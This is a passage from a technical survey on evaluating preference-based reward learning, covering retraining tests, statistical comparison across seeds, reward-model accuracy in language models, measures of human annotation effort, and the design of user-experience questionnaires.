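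In a second experiment, the agent moves around a 20 by 20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the simulated user saw little of the outside room, and the network's rewards for that room were close to arbitrary. Some squares outside received higher rewards than any inside. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original, probably because the networks' arbitrary errors partly cancelled out. The original agents performed about the same either way, so scoring them alone would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

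These failures do not always occur. In a smaller grid, extra practice did not noticeably harm the new agents, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards eventually grew. All the experiments used simulated users and simple true rewards, and only one involved continuous movement, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Whether retraining matters depends on what the reward is for. Someone who needs one robot to do one job can keep the original policy and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that in this case the method has learned a policy, with the reward as a training aid. Retraining is the right test if the reward will later be used with a different robot or a stronger algorithm. Training several new agents on each reward also helps with the earlier problem of identifying what caused a failure. If all of them fail, the reward is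 the likely cause, but a single failure may be due to chance.

### Variation between runs

Runs of the same method differ because random numbers decide the networks' starting weights, how the agent explores and often which queries the person sees. A random seed fixes these numbers, so researchers repeat each experiment with several seeds. Muslimani and Taylor used five. They added SDP to four existing methods on nine tasks, and these are some of the final success rates, with 95% intervals:

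| Task | Existing method | Without SDP (%) | With SDP (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 10 ± 14 | 66 ± 21 | 0.003 |
| Door-lock | PEBBLE | 38 ± 30 | 80 ± 8 | 0.035 |
| Drawer-open | PEBBLE | 4 ± 7 | 36 ± 25 | 0.045 |
| Drawer-open | MRN | 20 ± 35 | 56 ± 40 | 0.136 |
| Window-open | PEBBLE | 34 ± 37 | 54 ± 26 | 0.234 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an improvement at least this large if SDP made no difference. These values match one-sided tests, which measure evidence only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would double them, and the values in the second and third rows would no longer be below the usual threshold of 0.05.

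The entry 20 ± 35 is exactly what five runs produce if one opens the drawer every time and the other four never do. The interval is too narrow because it uses a formula meant for large samples. The standard formula for five runs gives ± 56.

Rows like these are weak evidence individually, but the full set is stronger. SDP significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations. If SDP had no effect, the 72 tests, two for each combination, would produce about four false positives at a 5% threshold, so chance can't explain most of the 23.

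Researchers measure the speed of learning by the area under the learning curve, which plots the score against training steps. A method that learns quickly has a larger area, even if a slower one eventually catches up. A difference can be significant in the final score but not in the area, or the reverse. On a running task, adding SDP to PEBBLE raised the final return from 583 to 705 (p = 0.062), and the p-value for the area was 0.006. Adding SDP to another method, SURF, on a task of balancing a pole on a cart gave a p-value of 0.039 for the final return and 0.074 for the area. Counting success on either measure gives a method two chances to pass, so researchers should choose the main one before they see the results. The final score matters more if training happens once in simulation, and the area matters more if a person has to be present while the method learns.

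The choice of average also matters. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one extreme run can't dominate the result. For the five drawer runs above, it would be 0%, while the ordinary mean is 20%. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but it hides that the method can work. It would also hide one disastrous run among five good ones, which is a serious drawback if the robot could hurt someone. With fewer than ten runs, plotting every learning curve is more informative, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) recommends doing so.

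The number of runs needed to compare two methods depends on the difference between their scores relative to the spread of those scores. Colas and colleagues simulated many comparisons to find how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Five to ten runs per method are enough if the difference is twice the standard deviation, about 20 if it equals the standard deviation, and up to 100 if it is half the standard deviation. With five runs and a difference of one standard deviation, the chance of detection is only about 27%. The difference for MRN in the drawer task is about 0.75 standard deviations, so five runs were far too few to show whether it is real.

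Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which compares two methods' mean scores without assuming that the scores vary equally. It was the most robust test when scores were skewed or had two peaks, although its false positive rate could still reach about 10% rather than the intended 5%. They therefore suggest a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, when in doubt. Bootstrap tests, which repeatedly resample the observed scores, gave too many false positives with fewer than 50 runs.

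### Asking people to judge the behaviour

True return doesn't measure whether people like the resulting behaviour, so some researchers ask them. The mini-golf study described earlier first appeared in Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Ten users each answered 50 questions in shuffled order. Each of three methods learned from 15 of a user's answers, and the remaining five tested the methods' predictions. The robot then took the best shot according to each learned reward, again in shuffled order, and the users rated the shots from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good).

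| Method | Reward model | Choice of queries | Prediction accuracy | Rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveGP | Gaussian process | Active | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| RandomGP | Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| ActiveLinear | Linear | Active | 0.62 | 3.4 |

ActiveLinear and RandomGP predicted users' answers equally well, but users rated the shots they produced 1.7 points apart. This is probably because accuracy depends on the whole reward function, while the rating depends only on its highest point. A linear reward can capture a user's general preference for shots to the left, and so predict many comparisons, but it can never give the highest reward to a target in the middle. A Gaussian process can do this even if it is often wrong elsewhere.

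The link between accuracy and ratings is rough because each accuracy is based on only 50 answers. Accuracies of 0.62 and 0.74 correspond to 31 and 37 correct predictions. The ratings have standard errors of about 0.7, and the paper reports significance tests only between ActiveGP and the other two methods, so part of the 1.7-point gap could be chance. A rating of one shot also doesn't show how the robot would play if someone removed the favourite target.

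People may rate behaviour differently if they know which method produced it. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by hiding the methods from their judges. Their simulated robot drives off-road to a goal. For 350 pairs of drives, human annotators picked the better one and ticked reasons, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. They added the learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to an ordinary task reward. They also tried regularisation, which penalises rewards that are large or change abruptly.

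Three annotators then watched pairs of drives labelled A and B in random order, and picked one or skipped the pair. The table gives each version's share of the choices, with the standard deviation across annotators, and the share of drives that reached the goal safely.

| Reward learned from | Chosen, weight 0.1 (%) | Chosen, weight 0.2 (%) | Success, weight 0.1 (%) | Success, weight 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
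| Preferences only | 33 ± 6 | 23 ± 5 | 67 | 65 |
| Preferences and reasons | 65 ± 7 | 67 ± 5 | 73 | 68 |
| Preferences, regularised | 68 ± 8 | 82 ± 4 | 75 | 82 |
| Preferences and reasons, regularised | 67 ± 5 | 80 ± 5 | 78 | 73 |

The annotators couldn't favour a method by name, and they largely agreed that the version with preferences only was the worst. This is good evidence about these three people and these drives, but it doesn't extend to users in general, because three people can't represent the range of tastes and their standard deviation doesn't measure the uncertainty about anyone else. The paper doesn't report how many pairs they judged or skipped, or make clear which policy each version competed against. If the opponent was the policy trained on the task reward alone, a score of 23% would mean the learned reward made the behaviour worse.

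The results also don't show that the reasons caused the improvement. Regularisation adds no information about what people want, yet the annotators judged that it did at least as well as the reasons, and adding reasons to it made almost no difference. A smoother reward may be easier to train on. If so, using preferences only did poorly partly because of a training problem, which the annotators could not have seen from the drives.

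### Does accuracy predict the policy in language models?

Developers of language models face the same question on a larger scale. They train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then use it to improve the policy, which here is the language model itself. Training the policy is expensive, so they would like to pick a reward model by its accuracy on a test set.

Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models. They trained all ten from the same language model but flipped a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data. They then treated each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as learned rewards. They used each learned reward to pick the highest-scoring of several finished answers (best-of-n sampling) and to train a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

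The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's normalised return was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict return, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. With PPO, the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would score if its policy always came second. Random label flips are also milder errors than the systematic mistakes real reward models make, such as favouring long answers, which a policy can learn to exploit.

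The choice of answers in the test may be part of the problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that a reward model scores only the current policy's answers during training, whereas benchmarks use answers from other models, so accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading. However, Wen and colleagues had found that testing on the policy's own answers raised the correlation only slightly for PPO and lowered it for best-of-n. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised it a little for both.

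All ten reward models in their experiment came from the same language model as the policy, so the experiment could not detect the effect of lineage that *RewardBench 2* later reported. Public reward models come from different language models, so accuracy may be a worse guide for developers choosing among them than the 0.61 suggests.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, and used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote reference explanations for the correct choices and judged whether each reward model had picked the right answer for the right reason.

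| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Wrong reason, Qwen3-14B (%) | Wrong reason, RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The last two columns give the share of correct choices that came with a wrong reason. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a kind reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply used bullet points. A policy trained on that reward learns to write bullet points.

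The learned reward rose steadily in both training runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward models' accuracy would not have predicted this, since RRM-32B scored slightly higher on two of the three benchmarks. A plausible cause is that RRM-32B made correct judgements for the wrong reasons. However, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which could also explain part of the difference, and a comparison of two reward models can't separate these explanations.

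Accuracy may be an even weaker guide when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-n results and 0.37 with their PPO results, while two older benchmarks had correlations of 0.14 or below. On NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the new benchmark scored 0.93 for PPO and the older ones scored 0.66 and 0.70. However, the published rank correlations are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few models even 0.37 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

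## Measuring training effort

Researchers usually measure effort by the number of answers a person gives. A method has high feedback efficiency if it learns a good reward from few answers. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), for example, Christiano and colleagues describe the goal as producing behaviour that people prefer while asking them as few questions as possible.

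Counting answers is easy and works with simulated users, but the count is only a proxy for effort because some questions take much longer than others. In *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) criticise much of the work on active learning for assuming that every question has the same annotation cost. Their example is sorting medical papers by relevance, where the time per paper depends on its length, its complexity and the reader.

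| Unit | What it counts | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Questions the person answered | All methods ask the same kind of question |
| Human minutes | Time spent on instructions, watching, deciding and waiting | The person's time is scarce |
| Environment steps | Single actions the agent takes while practising | The agent practises on a real robot |
| Computing time | Time the computer needs to choose questions and train the agent | The person has to wait for it |
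| Money | Wages, equipment and computing | The project has a fixed budget |

If researchers pay by the hour, their costs rise with the time participants spend. At $16 an hour, the rate in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), an eight-second comparison costs about 3.6 cents. If researchers pay a fixed fee per session, slower participants earn less per hour.

### Information per answer and per second

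The choice of unit can reverse a result. A question with two possible answers can provide at most one bit of information, and a person who picks the better option 88% of the time provides at most 0.47 bits per comparison. Suppose that comparing two trajectories takes 8 seconds and provides 0.5 bits, while ranking four takes 35 seconds and provides 1.2 bits. Ranking then provides more information per question but less per second.

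| Question (invented figures) | Bits per answer | Bits per second | Answers for 12 bits | Seconds for 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two | 0.5 | 0.063 | 24 | 192 |
| Rank four | 1.2 | 0.034 | 10 | 350 |

Ranking needs fewer than half as many answers but takes nearly twice as long in total, so plotting accuracy against the number of answers would favor the slower method.

People also answer some types of question faster than others. The 20 participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rated about 14.0 clips per minute but compared 8.7 pairs. On a simulated running task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. The time per question measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

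Even "answer" can be ambiguous, because it can mean one label or all the labels given for a pair of videos. In the freeform method of Torne and colleagues, annotators gave several labels after watching a pair once, so they produced each label about 1.85 times as fast as a single overall preference. On a task of putting toast on a plate, they produced about 1,477 labels from 295 pairs, or five per pair. If the same speed-up held on that task, each pair took about 2.7 times as long as one overall judgement.

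Torne and colleagues therefore gave the overall-preference method either the same number of pairs or roughly the same number of labels. For folding shorts, matching the number of labels was impractical, so they collected 1,336 overall preferences and made sure this took longer than collecting the freeform labels. This is close to comparing the methods at equal labeling time.

### Comparing methods at equal time

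*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods by how much human time they use. In the standard method, a person sees still images of two states of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The new method, CLRVis, shows 2,000 states as dots on a map, with similar states close together. The person hovers over the dots to see the images, draws loops around several clusters and ranks the clusters. The program treats every state in a higher-ranked cluster as better than every state in a lower-ranked one.

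Ranking three clusters of 50 states each would produce 7,500 comparisons this way. CLRVis would look extremely efficient or extremely wasteful depending on whether the ranking counted as one answer or 7,500. Measuring human time avoids this problem, so the table shows how long each method took to reach the standard method's best result.

| Task | Standard comparisons | CLRVis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
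| Robot arm reaches a fixed point | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 2.5 |
| Two-legged runner stands on its head | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 6.9 |

On a third task, in which a simulated swimmer curls into a horseshoe, both methods quickly matched an agent trained on the true reward.

Most of these times are estimates because simulated users answered most of the questions. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each standard comparison took 3 seconds, the lower end of the range from Christiano and colleagues. For CLRVis, a person timed a few rounds of ranking, and Zhang and colleagues used the average. They also assumed that the standard comparisons contained no mistakes, although the simulated cluster rankings contained some.

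These choices were meant to favour the standard method, but the figure of 3 seconds per comparison came from video clips, and people can probably compare two still images faster. At 3 seconds each, the standard method used 1,115 comparisons for the arm and 4,163 for the runner. If each had taken only 1 second, the standard method would have been faster than CLRVis for the arm but still less than half as fast for the runner. CLRVis's advantage is therefore much more convincing for the runner than for the arm.

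CLRVis may also need more environment steps. Zhang and colleagues accept this because simulated practice is easier to obtain than human time. On the arm task, the agent practised for 250,000 steps between rounds of feedback. A real robot taking 20 steps per second would need about three and a half hours for each round.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a related interface in which real people compared groups of videos. Participants gave 86.7% more preferences than they did with ordinary pairs in the same time. The gain in information was probably smaller, because one judgement about two groups produces several preferences with overlapping information.

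### Choosing questions by information per second

A program can also take answer times into account when it chooses questions. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this while learning to classify words as positive or negative. It doesn't learn a reward function, but it models rankings with the same Plackett-Luce formula as many reward learning methods.

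It can ask three kinds of question. The person can label one word as positive or negative, pick the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. To estimate answer times, the researchers recruited 101 people online and timed them on lists of two to eight words. With $n$ words in the list, the fitted times in seconds were:

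$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63\,n \qquad\qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41\,n$$

Each extra word adds little time to picking but more than four seconds to ranking. The next table lists these times with the number of simulated answers the program needed to classify 75% of words correctly, and gives the product of the two in the last column.

| Question | Possible answers | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
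|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick from four words | 8 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words | 120 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking reduced the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, and picking was slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then chose the type of question and the length of the list to maximise

$$\text{information rate} = \frac{\text{expected information from the answer}}{\text{expected time to answer}}$$

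Ranking ten words worked best, reducing learning time by more than 57% compared with labels. Among the picking questions, lists of three words were best. Picking from ten words reduced the error faster per answer but more slowly per second.

The saving is a prediction that combines times from real people with answers from simulated users. It also relies on extrapolation, because nobody in the timing study ranked ten words, and nobody labelled single words without also picking or ranking. The 4.37 seconds for a label seems to be the average of what the two formulas predict for a list of one word. If a label took 2 seconds, 1,310 labels would take 44 minutes, and labelling would be the fastest method in the table.

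The formulas also describe averages much better than individual answers. List length explained 11% of the variation in picking times and 37% of the variation in ranking times. Ranking may also lead to more mistakes. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, 83 of the 101 remained for picking and 63 for ranking. A time model that leaves out these failures can make ranking questions look efficient.

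### A study with people with paralysis

For some people, answering each extra question is physically tiring. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis (seven women and three men, average age 45), who watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen. The researchers tried to learn how fast each person wanted the robot to move, how often it should announce its actions and how far away it should stay.

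Each participant tried three methods, with the order varied between people:

- The questionnaire asked them to choose a level for each setting in seven situations. It took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- The spoken or written feedback method let them comment freely on the video, and a language model turned the comments into rules for the robot. It took 6 minutes 16 seconds.
- The pairwise method asked them to compare every pair of configurations, 153 in total. The researchers stopped it after 30 minutes, when participants had completed only 41 comparisons on average.

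Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload survey. Free feedback had lower average workload than pairwise comparison on all six scales. Compared with the questionnaire method, it had lower mental and physical demand and participants felt they performed better, but effort and frustration were slightly higher. Without one person, who had done the pairwise method immediately before, free feedback scored lower on these two scales as well. The paper presents the scores only as a chart and reports no significance tests for them.

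Almost no current preference-based method would ask about every pair, so the pairwise baseline was not a fair representative of this approach. Shankar and colleagues argue that active query selection would still be too much work for these users, but they didn't test this claim. Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so ten comparisons, the number participants answered per task in *Asking Smarter Questions*, would take a little over seven minutes. That is only about a minute longer than free feedback, although ten answers might not be enough for this task. The pairwise sessions also lasted several times as long as the others, so part of the method's higher workload may reflect session length.

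The questionnaire was a stronger alternative to free feedback, which took two minutes longer. Shankar and colleagues object that researchers must write a new questionnaire for every new robot ability. This is reasonable, but it concerns the designer's effort, which the study didn't measure. The study also didn't compare the robot behaviour each of the three methods would produce, so it can't show which method makes the best use of a person's time.

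Training methods that take the same number of minutes can also differ in physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares its participants' workload scores with data from an earlier study by Merker and colleagues, in which people taught a robot by guiding its arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering preference queries and 31.7 for guiding the arm.

### Costs that a count of answers leaves out

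Before giving feedback, people have to learn the task and the interface. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants read instructions and rated as many practice clips as they liked, and the whole session took about an hour. After practicing, they rated 159 clips of a simulated arm, and the researchers trained each reward on a random 100 of those ratings. Counting only those 100 therefore leaves out the practice and more than a third of the ratings given after it. The time spent learning matters most for methods that need few answers. If the instructions take ten minutes, reducing ten 8-second comparisons to five saves only 40 seconds.

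Clip length also affects training effort. The same study used clips of 200 steps because people couldn't judge the behaviour properly from 50. Much longer clips would have taken more time to watch and made it harder for the program to learn which part of the behaviour earned the rating. People in two studies may therefore have spent very different amounts of time watching clips, even if each study collected 100 answers.

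People may also have to wait for the next question. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the program took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and several users complained. Adding that wait to the invented example would reverse its result again. A comparison would take 53 seconds for 0.5 bits and a ranking 80 seconds for 1.2 bits, so ranking would provide more information per second. The two rates are equal when the wait is about 11 seconds, so a faster computer could change which question is better.

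*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) accounts for the time spent choosing questions by plotting accuracy against time. Choosing one question at a time was slow because the program had to repeat its calculations after every answer. Random questions avoided these calculations but often provided little new information. Choosing a varied batch of questions worked better than either method.

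Skipped questions take time but may not be counted. Torne and colleagues let annotators mark two trajectories as equal on a criterion, then dropped those labels from training. If people spend 8 seconds on every comparison and skip a fifth of them, each usable answer takes 10 seconds. *Residual Reward Models* instead asked volunteers to avoid "equal" answers where possible. This produces more usable answers, but some may be little better than guesses.

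Finally, people get tired. Herde and colleagues' general model of annotation accounts for this by letting a person's answers change over a session. Fatigue can greatly reduce the information a person provides, even if they keep answering at the same speed. If the chance of picking the better option falls from 88% to 75%, the most information a comparison can provide falls from 0.47 to 0.19 bits. None of the studies discussed here measured how quickly answers worsen during a session. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues placed attention checks at the beginning, middle and end, but used them to exclude participants, not to track a decline.

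### What a study should log

Researchers can record most of these costs automatically. A useful log would contain:

- **Each question:** when the program started computing it, when it appeared, when the person answered, the length of the clips and any replays
- **Each response:** the answer itself, including ties, skips and answers that the researchers later discarded
- **The session:** time spent on instructions and practice, breaks, the order of the methods and the position of each question
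- **Repeated questions:** a few early questions asked again near the end, to show whether answers became less consistent
- **The machine's work:** environment steps, computing time and the hardware
- **Payment:** the amount and whether it depended on time, answers or sessions

The log should keep each participant's times separate, because people differ a lot. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, three groups of 12 people each answered 30 queries. People who compared mushrooms both overall and feature by feature took significantly longer than people who only compared them overall. A third group made both kinds of comparison and also described their preferences in words, yet did not take significantly longer than the overall-comparison group. Extra work is unlikely to save time, so differences between participants probably affected the result.

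With separate timestamps, other researchers can recompute effort for their own situation, for example by removing the waiting time if they have a faster computer. The timestamps can also improve the learned reward. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times give evidence of how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) learned preferences between images from both choices and response times, and its method did significantly better than methods that used only the choices.

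## Measuring user experience

Researchers use questionnaires, rankings and open-ended questions to learn whether people found a robot's questions confusing and whether they would want to teach it again. Timestamps only measure how long the teaching took. The term "user experience" loosely covers several different opinions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### What researchers ask

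The NASA-TLX workload survey has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In many studies, people rate each from 0 to 20, and researchers average the six. A low performance score means the person felt successful, so lower is better on every scale. The survey measures how taxing the task was but doesn't cover whether the robot seemed to learn.

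Other questionnaires consist of statements, called items, that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale is a set of related items whose scores researchers add up or average. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) used separate scales for how easy a robot's questions were to answer and how well its final behaviour matched what the person wanted. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used two published scales of four items each. One measures perceived ease of use and the other perceived behavioural adaptation, the sense that the robot is changing because of the person's teaching. Participants in the 2024 study also ranked three methods from worst to best.

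| What it measures | Instrument | Sample item or task |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | NASA-TLX | Rate mental demand from low to high |
| Ease of answering | Two items by Habibian and colleagues | "I found it easy to answer the robot's questions." |
| Ease of use | Perceived ease of use scale | "I find the robot easy to teach." |
| Sense that the robot is learning | Perceived behavioural adaptation scale | "The robot has become more competent over time because of my interaction with it." |
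| Satisfaction with the result | Two items by Habibian and colleagues | "The robot's learned behavior matched my preferences." |
| Trust | Trust Perception Scale-HRI | "What percent of the time was the robot reliable" |
| Overall choice | Forced ranking | Put the methods in order, without ties |

These categories overlap. One item on the ease-of-use scale concerns getting the robot to do what the person wants, which depends on both what the robot learned and how the person taught it. Trust scales also differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares the Trust Perception Scale, which mainly covers judgements of the robot's performance, with a scale for industrial robots that covers feelings, such as unease at how the robot moves. A robot arm that never fails but swings close to someone's face could score well on the first scale and badly on the second.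 Two studies that report higher trust may therefore have measured different things. *Can Quadruped Navigation Robots be Used as Guide Dogs?* (2022) describes a more careful approach, with separate questionnaires for workload, usability, trust and satisfaction.

A forced ranking comes closest to measuring which method people would choose. It also avoids the problem that one person's 5 may be another person's 7. However, it makes people state a preference even if they have none, and it doesn't show whether the top-ranked method is good, how much better it is than the others, or why people prefer it.

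### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives repeatable results for the same person, and valid if it measures what researchers intend it to measure. Most studies check only one part of reliability, which is whether people answer related items consistently. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If all the items vary equally, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

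where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them. Researchers first reverse the scores of negative items, such as "The robot's questions were hard to answer." They usually accept an alpha of at least 0.7.

A low alpha can reveal a bad scale. Habibian and colleagues tried to measure whether the robot seemed to improve with a two-item scale. One item was about the robot learning from the person's answers, and the other was about it asking things it already seemed to know. Alpha was only 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between the items, so they left the scale out of their statistical tests. A robot can improve and still ask needless questions, so the two items are not opposites.

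Alpha can be high even when items correlate weakly or when a scale measures two different things. Two items must correlate at 0.54 for alpha to reach 0.7, but ten items need an average correlation of only 0.19. Suppose a scale has two items about ease that correlate at 0.9, two items about liking the robot that also correlate at 0.9, and correlations of 0.3 between the pairs. The average correlation is 0.5 and alpha is 0.8, although ease and liking are clearly separate. Factor analysis, which finds groups of items that vary together, would reveal the two groups.

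A very high alpha can mean that a scale's items are nearly duplicates. In the study by Dennler and colleagues, the behavioural adaptation scale had an alpha of 0.97, but its four items all end with almost the same words, so participants may have been answering one question four times. No value of alpha shows that a scale is valid, because people can answer consistently even when the questions measure something other than what was intended.

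Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, examined 110 papers from the 2016 to 2019 meetings of the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. Only three both designed their Likert scales and tested the results properly. About 37% had at least one design problem, such as too few items or no reported alpha, and 56% didn't confirm that their data met the assumptions of their statistical tests. Some papers tested related items separately without correcting for the higher chance of a false positive. When the reviewers applied that correction, about 40% of the results in those papers were no longer significant. A paper could fail just by leaving out a check, so the other 107 didn't necessarily reach wrong conclusions. Schrum and colleagues admit to similar lapses in their own work.

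They recommend at least four items for a complex opinion. Random errors partly cancel out across items, so averaging four items with independent errors halves the typical error. A single item such as "Do you trust this robot?" is also not enough because it captures only one side of trust and gives researchers no way to calculate alpha. Single items can work for simple, concrete questions, such as how much someone likes a product, so "Do you like this vibration?" may be enough on its own.

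The wording of items also matters, because people tend to agree with statements they are given. In one study that Schrum and colleagues cite, 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed when it was reworded to mean the opposite. Including both positive and negative items reduces this bias, but negative items can confuse people or not be true opposites of the positive ones, as in the scale with an alpha of 0.25.

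Using a published scale avoids some of these problems, though published scales vary in quality too. The HRI Scale Database uses 13 criteria to rate how well developers built and tested their scales. Of two questionnaires about impressions of robots, the Robotic Social Attributes Scale scores 85 out of 100 and the Godspeed scale scores 23. Scales earn points when their developers report relevant information, so a low score means that evidence is missing, not that the scale failed a test.

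### Queries that show what the robot has learned

Habibian and colleagues studied how a robot's questions affect what people think it has learned. For example, a robot may have learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative query may compare a low path that ends in a neat stack with a high path that doesn't stack the dishes at all. The person sees both differences and wrongly concludes that the robot hasn't yet learned to stack. If both paths ended in a neat stack, the person would see that the robot only had to learn the height.

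Their method predicts what the person will conclude. It summarises the robot's knowledge as $z$, which contains the average and standard deviation of each feature in the behaviour the robot would currently choose. It assumes that people expect a query $Q$ to resemble that behaviour:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\|(\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z\|^2\right)$$

$\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and standard deviation of the features across the query's options. For example, suppose the robot would place the dishes exactly on the stack (distance 0, with no uncertainty) and carry them at a height of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both options place the dishes exactly on the stack and their heights are 0.2 and 0.8, the query matches $z$ exactly and the exponential is 1. If the heights are 0 and 1 and the distances from the stack are also 0 and 1, the exponential falls to 0.58.

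The robot then chooses the query with the highest value of

$$\text{expected information gain} + \lambda \times b_H(z^*)$$

where $b_H(z^*)$ is how strongly the person should now believe the truth about what the robot knows, judging by its last few queries. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to informing the person. As the robot learns, each answer has less left to teach it, so its queries gradually shift from gathering information to showing what it knows.

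In an online survey, 50 people watched queries that the robot had chosen only to reveal its knowledge, and they correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about. In simulations with 100 users, the combined method had about the same regret as purely informative queries and was about as good as purely revealing queries at showing users what the robot knew. The simulated users learned no more about the robot's knowledge from purely informative queries than from random ones. However, they drew their conclusions with the same formula that the combined method optimises, which strongly favoured it on this measure.

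Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. Each person taught every task twice, once with purely informative queries and once with the combined method, and answered eight queries each time. They rated the combined method's queries as easier to answer, more revealing and more focused on particular parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.233).

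These p-values are probably too small. The tests had 78 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence, but comparing ten people's average ratings would give only nine, so the tests must have treated several ratings from the same person as independent. The ratings also don't establish that the two methods learned equally well, because a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The experiment's objective measure was how closely the queries resembled the learned behaviour. It showed that the combined method's queries moved towards that behaviour, but not how accurate the reward was, so the evidence for equal learning comes mainly from the simulations.

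A follow-up study with ten new people tested whether the better ratings had practical benefits. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 queries with the combined method, participants recognised that the robot had learned which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup, but not which cup to pick up. With purely informative queries, they were unsure about all three.

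In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was typically ready, with regret below a set threshold, after two to four queries. People who taught it with the combined method stopped after about six, while those given purely informative queries answered all 12, the maximum. This is stronger evidence than a rating of trust because participants acted on their opinion, and stopping early meant they answered about half as many questions.

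A simpler interface might have achieved much of this saving. Dennler and colleagues let participants press a button at any time to see the behaviour with the highest estimated reward. Habibian and colleagues didn't test purely informative queries with such a button, so part of the benefit may come from showing people the robot's progress in any form rather than from choosing different queries.

### Do people rate the process or the result?

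People who like a robot's final behaviour may rate the teaching process more favourably because of it. In the first in-person study, Habibian and colleagues reduced this risk by asking participants about the questions before showing them the learned behaviour. The result could still have affected the ratings somewhat, because the combined method's later questions showed behaviour close to what the robot had learned, and participants may have liked the questions partly because they liked the options shown.

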